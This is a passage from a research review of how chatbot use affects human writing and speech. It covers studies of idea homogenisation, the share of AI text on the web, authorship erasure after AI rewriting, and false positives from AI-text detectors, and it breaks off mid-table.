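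Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 university students for a month. On the first day they all worked alone. For the next five days, 31 had ChatGPT running GPT-4 and 30 did not, and on the seventh day everyone worked alone again. Each day the students had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick, and they also had an open-ended problem, such as inventing new functions for virtual-reality glasses. On day 30 they listed unusual uses for a sponge, without ChatGPT.

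ChatGPT made the ideas more novel and useful in the eyes of raters who didn't know which group had produced them, and this advantage had largely gone by day 7. The team also measured how much the ideas within each group resembled each other. It used SBERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

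similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means the answers are largely unrelated. As a cruder check on wording, the team counted the strings of more than two characters that answers shared. The results for the unusual-uses task were as follows.

| Day | Similarity, control group | Similarity, ChatGPT group | Shared strings, control group | Shared strings, ChatGPT group |
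|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all unaided) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 3.44 | 3.51 |
| 2 to 6 (average) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 3.15 | 7.59 |
| 7 (all unaided) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 2.76 | 3.74 |
| 30 (all unaided) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 1.45 | 2.34 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that homogenisation persisted after ChatGPT was gone. The gap in similarity on day 30 is statistically significant and a little under half the size of the gap during the five days.

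It is hard to put much weight on this result, though. The gap was larger three weeks after ChatGPT's withdrawal than on the day after, whereas a fading habit should make it shrink. The team also mapped the ideas in two dimensions and measured the area they covered. The two groups covered the same area on day 7 (0.22), and the former ChatGPT users covered less only on day 30 (0.15 against 0.23). The evidence for a lasting effect therefore comes mainly from one three-minute task about a sponge. If students answered that follow-up at home, some may have opened ChatGPT, and those who had spent a week using it were the most likely to. The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its text reports no difference in novelty on day 30, but one of its tables gives a significant difference in favour of the former ChatGPT users (p = 0.038).

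*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment with more students and much tighter control. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes in supervised computer labs to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Some labs, chosen at random, could use AI. Those labs had a ChatGPT account already open, and about 70% of the students in them used it. About a week later, 205 of the 211 students came back and, without AI or advance notice of another test, wrote a 20-minute essay on a different question about the same topic.

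Pangram, the detector described earlier, flagged 6.6% of the control group's text in the first session. The share was 22.2 percentage points higher in the group with access to AI. A week later the difference was 0.7 points, well within the range of chance. Contractor and Reyes also measured similarity much as the Peking team had, by averaging the cosine similarity between each essay and the others on the same question. AI access changed the average similarity by 0.003 in the first session, against a control average of 0.788, and the effect was still near zero in the second.

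A week later, the students who had been allowed AI scored 3.9 points higher on a knowledge test, and graders rated their unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations better overall, although both results are only borderline significant. Graders also rated the essays 0.27 standard deviations higher for style and clarity (p = 0.029). That is the only hint that the students' prose itself had changed, and knowing the subject better would explain it just as well. The students who had mainly let ChatGPT write for them lost their whole advantage in essay quality, but there were only about six of them.

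### Why the two results differ

The two experiments measured similarity differently. In one, students went on producing similar work for a month, while in the other, at Middlebury, they never did, even while using ChatGPT. The Middlebury measure responds almost entirely to subject matter. Two essays on the same question had an average similarity of 0.79, two on the same topic but different questions 0.72, and two on different topics 0.16. Everyone in a comparison group had the same question and the same introductory reading. The measure did not change in the first session, when Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the AI group's text as chatbot prose, so it could hardly detect a few leftover words a week later.

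Listing uses for a brick is a different sort of task because people can answer in almost any way. The students' ideas therefore began far apart, and ChatGPT had plenty of room to make them more alike. Someone who has watched it produce uses for everyday objects for five days may remember the kinds of use it tends to suggest and apply them to a sponge. That would make people's ideas more alike without changing their style. The shared strings don't settle whether style changed too, because people who name the same uses will also share words.

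The amount of exposure also differed. One group worked with ChatGPT on ten tasks over five days. The other had access to it for at most 35 minutes, and nearly a third of that group never opened it. It would not be surprising if only the longer exposure had a lasting effect.

The most important limitation for heavy users is that the Middlebury control group also included people who used chatbots, since more than 80% of students at the college already used AI by then. The experiment therefore tested whether one more session adds anything to a couple of years of use. If regular use had already changed how these students write, it would have changed both groups equally, and comparing them would not show it. Contractor and Reyes allow for this by listing students whose natural style resembles a chatbot's among the possible reasons Pangram flagged 6.6% of the control group's text, along with false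 positives and students who broke the rules.

The classroom study gives solid evidence that a single session with ChatGPT leaves no style that a good detector can find a week later. The evidence for lasting similarity of ideas is much weaker, and the experiment needs repeating with more people and more than one follow-up task. Unlike the picture game, neither study tested whether a person goes on choosing a particular word. Bringing picture-game players back after a week would be cheap and would show whether the 36-point gap lasts that long.

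### What heavy users report

Some people who work with chatbots all day are sure that the chatbots have changed them. Tech Times UK's *Tech Investor Says AI Is Affecting How She Talks* (2026) retells Wall Street Journal interviews. Sara Wimmercranz, a venture capitalist in Stockholm, opened a work gathering by saying it was not just a morning catch-up but a reset, and recognised the pattern as a chatbot's. She also finds herself giving colleagues lavish compliments, which she considers un-Swedish. Will Barnett, who runs recruitment at a startup near San Francisco, thinks he still talks normally, but his emails and Slack messages sound so much like AI that he rewrites them. "It's trained me to be more like it, instead of the reverse," he says.

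These personal accounts have the usual weaknesses of testimony. A reporter looking for people who talk like chatbots will find them, and people who have noticed no change have nothing to report. People are also poor judges of changes in their own language. Once they learn that "not just X but Y" is a chatbot pattern, they start to hear it in their own sentences, including ones they would have said in 2015. In the picture game, 97% of players didn't notice the planted vocabulary that was shaping their own. Self-reports therefore probably exaggerate the use of well-known chatbot idioms and miss the ordinary ones.

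The interviews are still a useful guide to what to measure. Barnett says he produces the chatbot idiom unaided and then takes it out before anyone sees it, so a count of marker words in his sent messages would show neither uptake nor avoidance. Wimmercranz's compliments are a matter of manners as much as vocabulary, and no word list would catch them.

Startup founders tell Allie K. Miller, an AI consultant in New York, that "cave man speak", the clipped style they use for instructions to AI, has spread to their conversations with people. They ask things like "Why no bullets?" If they are right, heavy chatbot use has changed their language, but made them sound less like a chatbot.

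Daniel Wolkowitz, who works at an AI startup in San Francisco, has trouble telling messages his colleagues wrote themselves from ones a chatbot drafted, even though heavy users tend to be good at spotting AI text. He suspects that people are starting to write like chatbots naturally, but he calls this a hunch, and the messages would look the same to him if his colleagues were using a chatbot.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Jaques, 2026) reports that people who relied heavily on a language model for an essay were significantly more likely to say that the result was less creative and not in their voice. Because they had the model's help, their essays don't show how they write alone. But the responses suggest that heavy users can still tell a chatbot's voice from their own, at least over a whole essay.

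### The missing study of heavy users

No study seems to have followed the same people for months or years and related how much they use chatbots to how they write or speak without them. Anderson's team called for such work on speech after its podcast study. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), a study of the traces of a writer's native language in scientific abstracts, mentions that familiarity with chatbot text may gradually change writing norms, but leaves the question outside its scope.

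As a first check, two research teams could test whether heavier users of AI produce more chatbot idioms, with very little extra work. Contractor and Reyes asked students how often they use AI and when they started, and they have 205 unaided essays by the same students. Yakura and colleagues have recordings of speech and a record of how often each speaker uses chatbots.

Chatbot idioms are rare and the texts are short, which makes a difference between heavy and light users hard to detect. Suppose people use some set of these idioms once per 1,000 words, and heavy use raises that to 1.3 times. Even if people differed in no other way, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would take about 200,000 words from each group. The Middlebury follow-up essays would come to about 100,000 words if each were 500 words long. A correlation also wouldn't show that chatbot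 use caused the difference. Heavy users are more likely to work in technology, where colleagues talk this way too, and people who already liked polished, formal prose may be quicker to take to chatbots.

Settling the matter would take a study more like the picture game, but lasting months. Several hundred volunteers would agree to let researchers alter the wording of the chatbot they use every day, without being told how. The researchers would randomly assign each volunteer a few target expressions, including uncommon formal words and sentence patterns as well as pairs like "mug" and "cup". The software would log how much chatbot text each person received, which would be more reliable than asking them.

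Every month or so, the volunteers would speak and write under supervision without a chatbot, continuing for half a year after the altered wording stopped. Tasks that force a choice between the target and an alternative would get around the shortage of words, as the pictures did. The researchers would also need to record every keystroke, because a person like Barnett deletes the evidence while writing.

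If heavy users picked up the idioms assigned to them but not those assigned to other volunteers, neither workplace fashion nor an earlier taste for formal prose could explain it. Comparing the effect at different levels of use would show whether an hour a day does much more than ten minutes. If heavy users changed no more than light users, chatbot words in podcasts would look more like a fashion people pick up from each other than a personal habit.

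Such a study would start from today, so it could not measure what people have absorbed since 2022. For that, researchers would need to compare writing the same people did before ChatGPT, such as old school essays and emails, with new work done under supervision. They could also compare users of different models. Someone who has used Claude for two years should have drifted more towards Claude's idioms than towards ChatGPT's, a pattern that a general change in English would not produce.

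## The written record: more similar texts and weaker traces of the writer

The web and archives hold a great deal of dated writing, so researchers can compare texts from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. That writing has changed a lot, but chatbots now write a good part of it, which makes it hard to see people picking up chatbot style in their own writing.

### How much of the web is AI text

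Pew Research Center published the best-known count of AI text on the web in August 2026. Its researchers used Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives public web pages about once a month. They drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 in all. Open Pangram, a freely available detector related to Pangram, scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). Pew counted a page as AI-written or substantially AI-edited if it scored 0.2 or more.

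By this count, 10% of the pages in the July 2026 sample were AI text. Many pages on the web are older than ChatGPT, and among pages dated after its release the share was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, so the pages behind the 35% figure may not be typical.

Pew also counted familiar chatbot idioms on the pages published after ChatGPT's release. The figures are uses per 10,000 words.

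| Idiom | January to June 2023 | July to December 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Comma before "and" in a list | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
| 27 marker words and phrases | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| "Not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Even the earliest pages in the table date from after the launch, so it has no baseline for comparison. Most of the rise in marker words and in "not just X" happened within 2023, and both have grown slowly since. Few pages in a crawl from early 2023 could have been published after November 2022, so the first column probably rests on a small sample, and the doubling of marker words is less certain than it looks. The increase in em dashes came later, mostly after 2024, and is easier to believe.

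Medical preprints offer a cleaner before-and-after comparison. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that the share of preprints with an em dash in the discussion section roughly tripled after chatbots became available, to almost one in five in 2025. The standard sections of the same papers, such as funding statements, barely changed, so a change in typesetting is an unlikely cause. A test using a false launch date, set before chatbots became available, showed no effect.

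The detector flagged 1.09% of Pew's .com pages from the first half of 2021, when hardly anyone was publishing text by language models, so its false-positive rate on web pages is roughly 1%. That rate has little effect on a total like Pew's, but it matters a great deal to a writer whose page is wrongly flagged. As a check, Pew also ran Pangram's commercial detector on 62,370 of the pages, and it flagged very few of the early ones.

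A detector also misses some AI text, and this affects the total more. If *p* is the true share of AI pages, *s* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then

share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

When a detector flags 10% of pages and has a false positive rate (*f*) of 1%, the true share of AI pages is about 10% if it catches 90% of them and 18% if it catches only half.

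Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, made this kind of correction for 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages, estimating error rates separately by language, length and kind of site. They concluded that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-written or AI-edited text. For English pages alone the figure was 32.8%, three times Pew's. Part of the gap arises because they left out pages with less than 500 characters of running text, which were 42% of the captured pages. But even if every page Pew flagged were among the other 58%, Pew's share would rise only to about 17%. Much of the remaining gap presumably comes from the correction for missed AI text, which depends on how closely the test collections used to estimate the miss rate resemble the web. The correction is imperfect, since for some groups of sites it still gives an AI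 share of up to 4.9% in 2019.

### Why these counts cannot show uptake

Pew's figures for idioms are averages over pages by people and pages by chatbots:

average rate = p × (rate on AI pages) + (1 − p) × (rate on human pages)

If people still write "not just X, it's Y" 0.87 times per 10,000 words, as in early 2023, AI text would have to account for the whole increase since then. With 35% of pages AI-written and pages about equally long, the AI pages would need to use the phrase 5.1 times per 10,000 words, about six times the human rate, to produce the 2026 average. The same calculation gives a factor of 3.7 for em dashes and 4.4 for the marker words. Several chatbots exceed human rates by more than that on their favourite phrases, so tool use could account for the whole increase. People may also have adopted some of these habits, but the figures give no reason to assume so.

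Deleting the flagged pages and counting idioms on the rest does not work, because the detector recognises AI text partly by its idioms. Pages by people who had absorbed many of these idioms would be among the first deleted, while lightly edited chatbot text would stay in.

Comparing real texts with generated ones has a similar limit. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that computational-linguistics papers since ChatGPT use fancier words ("enhance" for "improve") and a less varied vocabulary. It attributes the change to LLM use because chatbots produced the same features in text-generation experiments. LLM use very likely explains most of the change, but people who had picked up their style from chatbots would show the same features.

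Comparing people with their own earlier writing would be better. Thousands of bloggers and columnists were publishing long before 2022, and using a chatbot should affect their prose differently from absorbing its style. A chatbot that rewrites a text changes many features of its style at once. For *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrite 300 personal stories from sources such as Reddit and oral-history recordings, then measured 13 features of style, including sentence length, contractions and the share of function words. On every feature, all three models shifted the stories in the same direction, even when the prompt said only "rewrite".

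If a blogger's whole stylistic profile changes sharply within a month, the blogger has probably started using a chatbot to write. If "underscore" and "not just X" gradually become more common over two years while the rates of "of" and "but" stay the same, the better guess is that the blogger has picked up these habits from chatbot text. Light editing by a chatbot could look much the same, so researchers would need some texts written under supervision to learn how often this guess is right.

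*Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) retracts a researcher's earlier finding that chatbots had narrowed the language of conservatives more than that of progressives. The original measure depended on comment length. Using a measure that doesn't, the study followed the same people over time across six million comments from two forums, and found no convergence within authors and no distinct change when ChatGPT launched. Conservatives and progressives had become more alike, but that process had finished before the launch. Quick political comments are a reasonable place to look for people adopting chatbot language themselves, because few would bother to run such comments through a chatbot. But the data don't identify heavy chatbot users, and a change among a small minority would not show up in six million comments.

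### Less variety between texts

Texts can become more similar without anyone noticing a particular word. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, is the largest study of this change. It covers more than 880,000 texts, most of them in three dated collections: 318,490 stories from a Reddit creative writing forum, 379,583 local news articles from the American site Patch, and 80,238 computer science preprint abstracts.

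The team scored each text for the complexity of its writing and calculated the variance of each month's scores. A low variance means that the texts from that month were similarly complex. In all three collections, the variance fell more steeply after ChatGPT's release than before it. For the preprints, it had already been falling and then fell nearly three times as fast.

The results for individual collections differ in strength. In the Patch articles, variance dropped sharply right at the launch, but local reporters can hardly have adopted ChatGPT en masse within weeks, so chatbots are not a convincing cause. That collection also ends in November 2023. The team then tested whether the share of texts flagged by a detector helped to predict later changes in variance. It did for the preprints, at a delay of five months, and for Reddit, at twenty months, but there was no significant link for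 Patch. The Reddit test estimates about 40 coefficients from some 60 months of data, so its very small p-value is somewhat suspect.

An experiment gives firmer evidence about tool use. Researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The rewrites largely kept the original meaning, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is identical. According to the paper's summary, the variance of writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. The main results, for a prompt to rephrase and a prompt to fix grammar, are a little less uniform. Variance fell significantly, by 18% to 51%, in ten of the twelve combinations of model, prompt and collection. In one other combination it fell by a smaller amount that could be chance, and when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts, it rose by 23%.

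Kosch and colleagues think their analysis of 44 years of CHI conference papers contradicts the claim that texts are becoming more similar. They analysed the full text of 14,262 papers, or 115.5 million words, and compared the conferences of 2021 to 2023 with those of 2024 to 2026. Vocabulary became more varied, rising by 18.9% on a measure of how far a text runs before its words begin to repeat. Sentence lengths varied as much as before. The share of four-word sequences that appear in more than one paper was between 0.37% and 0.41% in the 2010s, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and fell to 0.39% in 2026.

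The wider vocabulary is weak evidence against homogenisation, because it reflects variety within each paper, whereas Sourati's team measured differences between texts. In van Nuenen's experiment, for example, the rewrites had a more varied vocabulary than the originals but were also more like one another. This would be expected if chatbots avoid repeating a word and all choose the same alternatives. The count of shared four-word sequences is a more direct test, and it suggests that CHI authors are not writing from a common template, but it would miss a shared style that does not use identical phrases.

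CHI prose has changed in other ways. Kosch's team trained a program to tell whether a paper came from before or after 2024 using only 157 function words, which have little to do with the topic. Given one paper from each period, it identified the later one about 86% of the time. When the dividing year was 2014 instead, it was right 58% of the time, not far above chance. The clearest single difference was that "of" became less common. Authors now write "user interface adaptation" where they used to write "adaptation of the user interface", and the papers are harder to read as a result.

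Chatbots can't have started this trend. Average word length began to rise in 2021 or 2022, and the 2021 papers were submitted in September 2020. Kosch's team therefore believes that chatbots accelerated it. The team did not follow individual authors, and the conference more than doubled in size between 2021 and 2026, so newcomers who write differently may also have contributed.

### Naming the author after a chatbot has rewritten the text

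Texts can become more alike on average while each writer remains easy to identify. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) tested identification directly with a measure they call the *Idiolect Erasure Rate*.

1. Collect texts by known authors from before chatbots. Malik and Awan used posts by 50 bloggers, emails by 20 employees of the energy company Enron, and news stories by 25 Reuters journalists.
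2. Set some texts by each author aside, and train a program on the others to name the author.
3. Have the program name the authors of the texts set aside, and record how often it is right.
4. Have an AI assistant rewrite those same texts, and test the program again.
5. Subtract the second accuracy from the first. The difference, in percentage points, is the Idiolect Erasure Rate.

They did this with two programs. One is stylometric and counts short strings of letters and words. The other, LUAR, is a neural network built to recognise authors. It represents each author by an average vector and attributes a new text to the author whose vector is nearest. Shuffling the words of the texts cut LUAR's accuracy from 71% to 20.5%, which suggests that it responds to style as well as subject matter. The table gives the percentage of texts that each program attributed correctly when the assistant was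 told to rewrite for clarity and professionalism.

| Texts | Chance | Stylometric program, before and after | Erasure | LUAR, before and after | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 2 | 81.0 → 42.5 | 38.5 | 81.5 → 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Enron email | 5 | 93.8 → 65.0 | 28.7 | 71.3 → 18.8 | 52.5 |
| Reuters news | 4 | 91.0 → 81.0 | 10.0 | 71.0 → 70.0 | 1.0 |

The Reuters result mostly reflects how journalists work. Each reporter covers a fixed subject, so a program can still identify the right one from the topic after the style has gone. When Malik and Awan used only function words, accuracy fell substantially on the news stories too.

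The loss depends on how much the assistant is asked to do. The stylometric program lost 5 points on the blogs when only grammar and spelling were corrected. LUAR lost 15 points after a conventional grammar checker, which does not generate text, and 66.5 after the full rewrite. Asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice helped the stylometric program but left most of LUAR's loss in place. Van Nuenen similarly found that a request to keep the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but did not alter their direction. Such prompts mostly stopped the models from adding their own flourishes, but were worse at keeping what the models tend to remove, such as contractions and "I".

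Malik and Awan mainly used a very small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, as the assistant, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash erased nearly as much, at 58.5 and 60.5 points on the blogs. Van Nuenen's work suggests that newer models don't erase less. A program using stylistic features matched GPT-5.4's rewrites to the original stories only 14.3% of the time, and did little better than chance on rewrites by Claude and Gemini.

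Having more of a person's messages helps less in identifying them if an assistant has rewritten the messages. In a set of 20 bloggers, LUAR identified every author once it had eight original posts from each. With rewritten posts, its accuracy stayed at about 50%, however many it had. That is still ten times the chance level, so the assistant had blurred but not completely removed the authors' styles.

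The program in the experiment always chose from a short list that included the true author, which is easier than identifying a stranger. Part of its success with the Enron emails came from signatures and quoted messages, and without them LUAR's loss was 39 points. The most important limit is that nobody tested human readers. A friend might recognise a rewritten email from its jokes or from what the writer chose to mention.

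Chatbot rewriting also weakens clues to a writer's traits, though less than it weakens clues to the writer's identity. Sourati's team trained programs to infer facts about authors, such as their age group, gender, politics and personality, and then tested them on versions that the three models had rewritten. Accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average. The drop was largest for age, where the score fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from guessing. GPT-3.5's rewrites made authors look older, more often male and more often Democratic than they were. Some clues survived, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study. For example, neurotic people's texts still contained more words for negative emotions.

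### A native language in English abstracts

People who learn English as adults often carry over habits from their first language. Japanese and Korean have no articles, for instance, and their speakers tend to use "the" less often in English. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, by Utami and Sasano, tests whether a program can still identify the first language of the people who wrote a scientific abstract. Utami and Sasano trained two open language models on 1,600 abstracts, mostly from before chatbots, by American, British, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean writers. They then tested the models on 1,200 computational-linguistics abstracts from three periods. Random guessing among the eight groups would be right 12.5% of the time.

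| Program | Up to 2015 | 2016 to 2022 | 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 72.8% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.8% | 62.8% | 59.0% |

Most of the decline came before ChatGPT. The drop between the first two periods is statistically significant for both programs, but the drop between the last two is not. Utami and Sasano point to machine translation, which became much more fluent in 2016 when Google moved to neural networks. A paper drafted in Japanese and put through a translator would have lost many traces of Japanese years before chatbots arrived.

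The averages hide considerable variation between groups. With Qwen3, the score for the Japanese group fell from 0.76 to 0.46 across the three periods, while the score for the Chinese group hardly changed (0.88 and 0.87). Utami and Sasano wonder whether Chinese researchers' use of domestic models explains this, but they have no data on which tools anyone used. Each group also has only 50 abstracts per period, including some duplicates where papers were scarce, and the group labels are guesses based on authors' names and institutions.

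When chatbots rewrote the abstracts, the traces faded much more than they had over the years. GPT-4o's rewriting cut Qwen3's score on the oldest abstracts from 0.73 to 0.46. The program classified most of the British authors' rewritten abstracts as American and recognised only 11% as British, down from 56% before rewriting. Utami and Sasano treat this loss as an upper bound, since few researchers have a chatbot rewrite every sentence.

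### What uptake alone could erase

The large losses all come from experiments in which a chatbot rewrote the text, so they are effects of using the tool. In the essay study by Jaques, heavy users felt that the result was not in their own voice, while those who had only asked the model for information or advice reported no such loss. The heavy users were still just as satisfied with the result as people who had no model, which suggests that the loss of voice will not put many people off.

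Uptake would probably do much less damage to an idiolect, and Burrows's Delta, which compares authors' rates for common words, helps to show why. If chatbots led everyone to use "but" slightly more, by the same amount, the difference between any two authors would be unchanged, and they would be as easy to tell apart as before. Authors become harder to distinguish only if they converge. Suppose each author moves a fraction λ of the way from their own rate, *z*, towards the chatbot's rate, *m*:

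new z = (1 − λ) × z + λ × m

The gap between two authors then shrinks by the same fraction, so if people moved 10% of the way, attribution would become somewhat harder but would not collapse as it did in the blog experiment. It is also unclear whether lasting changes extend to words like "but". People in the ChatGPT conversations that Blevins analysed did change their use of function words, but as far as anyone knows, the change lasted only for the conversation.

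Even if everyone's writing changed in the same way, the change would cause problems for anyone comparing a new text with an old one. An author who now uses "but" more often writes less like their own essays of 2020, although no more like anyone else. A teacher or court relying on old samples might then wrongly doubt that the author wrote the new text unaided.

Researchers could measure this by changing step 4 of Malik and Awan's method. They would test the program on messages that the same people had recently written under supervision, without a chatbot, rather than on old messages rewritten by an assistant. Because people's style drifts with age anyway, the researchers would also need a comparison from before chatbots, such as a program trained on writing from 2012 and tested on writing from 2018. If heavy chatbot users had become harder to recognise than that drift predicts, and light users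 had not, uptake would be the likely cause.

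## Human manuscripts that detectors call machine-written

Detecting AI text is easier than identifying an author, since a detector only has to tell two kinds of writing apart. Yet false-positive rates in studies of human writing range from 0% to 100%. Some of that spread comes from differences between the detectors themselves, and some from how researchers set them up.

### How detectors score a text

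The earliest method relies on *token statistics*. A token is a word or part of a word. The detector runs the text through a language model and records how probable each token was, given the ones before it. A common summary is *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, and N is the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity counts as a sign of AI. But people write predictable prose too, for instance when they have a small vocabulary in a second language or work in a field with many set phrases.

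Other detectors compare probabilities from language models with the values expected for that particular text. Binoculars, a well-known example, uses two models. It divides the text's perplexity under one of them by the *cross-perplexity*, which measures how improbable the other model's predictions are under the first. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so it does not by itself make a text look human. A low ratio means that the text is about as predictable as a model's own continuation would be. Formulaic human prose can also have a low ratio.

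Trained classifiers, such as Pangram, learn the features that separate human from machine-written texts in their training data, and these probably include chatbot idioms. They cannot distinguish an idiom written by a chatbot from the same idiom written by someone who has absorbed it.

A better algorithm can reduce these mistakes only so far, as Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, shows with a thought experiment. Suppose half of all texts come from people and half from chatbots, and a detector knows exactly how likely each source is to produce any given text x. The best it can do is pick the likelier source, and its average error is then

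smallest error = ½ × Σ min(P_H(x), P_A(x))

The sum runs over all possible texts and measures the overlap between the two kinds of writing. If they overlap by 6%, even this ideal detector is wrong 3% of the time. Longer texts usually help because they contain more evidence. People who pick up chatbot idioms presumably increase the overlap, though nobody has measured by how much. Human writing also has no single distribution, so the overlap may be tiny for novelists and considerable for engineers writing in their second language.

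### Essays by learners of English

The best-known evidence against detectors is a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell describes. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one. The 18 essays that all seven flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

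Liang's team then asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, and the average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%. The edits made the essays look more human because rarer words are harder to predict.

This result covers 91 essays and the detectors of early 2023, though it is often quoted as if it described detectors in general. Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and reported almost perfect separation of human and machine-written essays, with no disadvantage for non-native writers. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy and found no evidence that false positives were more common among international applicants. Pangram (2026) says that version 3.3 of its detector reduced false positives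 on non-native writing, which implies that earlier versions wrongly flagged some of it.

### The same document before and after an editor

Native and non-native writers also differ in what they write about and why, which weakens comparisons between them. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing two versions of each document, the customer's original and the one a native-speaking editor had corrected. The 135,389 documents date from 2018 to 2025 and came from Wordvice, a company that edits English for non-native speakers. Just over half came from its academic editing service, and 38% were for admissions.

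The editors worked on grammar, clarity and word choice while keeping the author's meaning. Under company rules, they were allowed to use AI only to catch mechanical errors, such as a verb that does not agree with its subject. In the median document, additions and deletions together equaled 17.5% of the original length.

The researchers ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions without adjusting them for this kind of text. They treated every flag on the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022 as a false positive, since hardly anyone could have used a chatbot by then. The table shows nine of the detectors. The last column gives the change in the average score, on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI).

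| Detector | Method | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Token statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% | +0.001 |
| Entropy | Token statistics | 99.8% | 99.9% | +0.017 |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 92.7% | 94.4% | +0.018 |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 75.8% | 70.1% | −0.044 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Comparison of probabilities | 24.7% | 30.1% | +0.038 |
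| MAGE | Trained classifier | 21.9% | 8.9% | −0.130 |
| LastDE+ | Comparison of probabilities | 19.5% | 26.4% | +0.031 |
| BiScope | Comparison of probabilities | 1.9% | 1.3% | −0.021 |
| Binoculars | Comparison of probabilities | 0.1% | 0.1% | +0.003 |

(The paper also gives a second set of rates for the same period, with 16.7% for MAGE and 0.0% for Binoculars, but the picture is much the same.)

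The same corrections cut MAGE's false positives by 13 percentage points and raised Fast-DetectGPT's by 5. A person wrote the original and a person corrected it, so a score that depended only on who or what wrote the text would hardly have changed. Heavier editing also moved the scores further. MAGE's average score fell by 0.032 in the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.214 in the most heavily edited fifth.

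Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes prose more predictable, which would raise the scores of detectors that rely on token statistics, while trained classifiers respond to other patterns. Their evidence is correlational, and the amount of editing explains at most 4% of the variation in score changes. Still, their suggestion fits with the TOEFL result, because polishing can make a text more or less predictable. ChatGPT's richer vocabulary made those essays less predictable, while an editor who replaces an odd phrase with the standard one makes a text more predictable.

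The headline range of 0% to 100% is less informative than it looks. The team used a formula to convert each detector's output to a 0-to-1 scale and counted everything above 0.5 as AI. For log-likelihood, a token statistic that flagged 99.6% of the originals, the formula puts the cut-off at a perplexity of about 148, while the average score of these documents corresponds to a perplexity in the twenties. Almost any competent English prose would fall below that cut-off and be flagged, so the 99.6% is weak evidence of how a sensibly calibrated detector of this type would perform.

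The near-zero rate for Binoculars is doubtful too. A low ratio is supposed to indicate AI, and *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which compares seven detectors, uses a cut-off of 0.85. But the formula Park and colleagues printed gives a higher AI score to a higher ratio. Unless they inverted the ratio, their version of Binoculars scored texts backwards. Their study included no AI-written texts, so they could easily have missed such a mistake.

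Park and colleagues say that the absolute rates depend on the cut-off and that the changes after editing are the more reliable result. The study has two other limitations. Gahye Jeong, one of the three researchers, works for Wordvice, which has an interest in showing that human editing can look like AI to a detector. All 13 detectors are public research tools, used off the shelf. The study gives good evidence that style alone can change a detector's score, but it doesn't show how often a university with a commercial detector would accuse an innocent student.

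### Commercial detectors on writing from before ChatGPT

The best evidence in favor of detectors comes from independent tests of commercial ones. These tests use writing from before ChatGPT, so practically every flag is an error.

The table gives the share of human writing that each detector flagged. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 passages from news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. The research group Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used 5,000 abstracts from the journal *PNAS*. Visokay and colleagues, in their study of AI text on the web, also ran Pangram on 20,100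 old web pages.

| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
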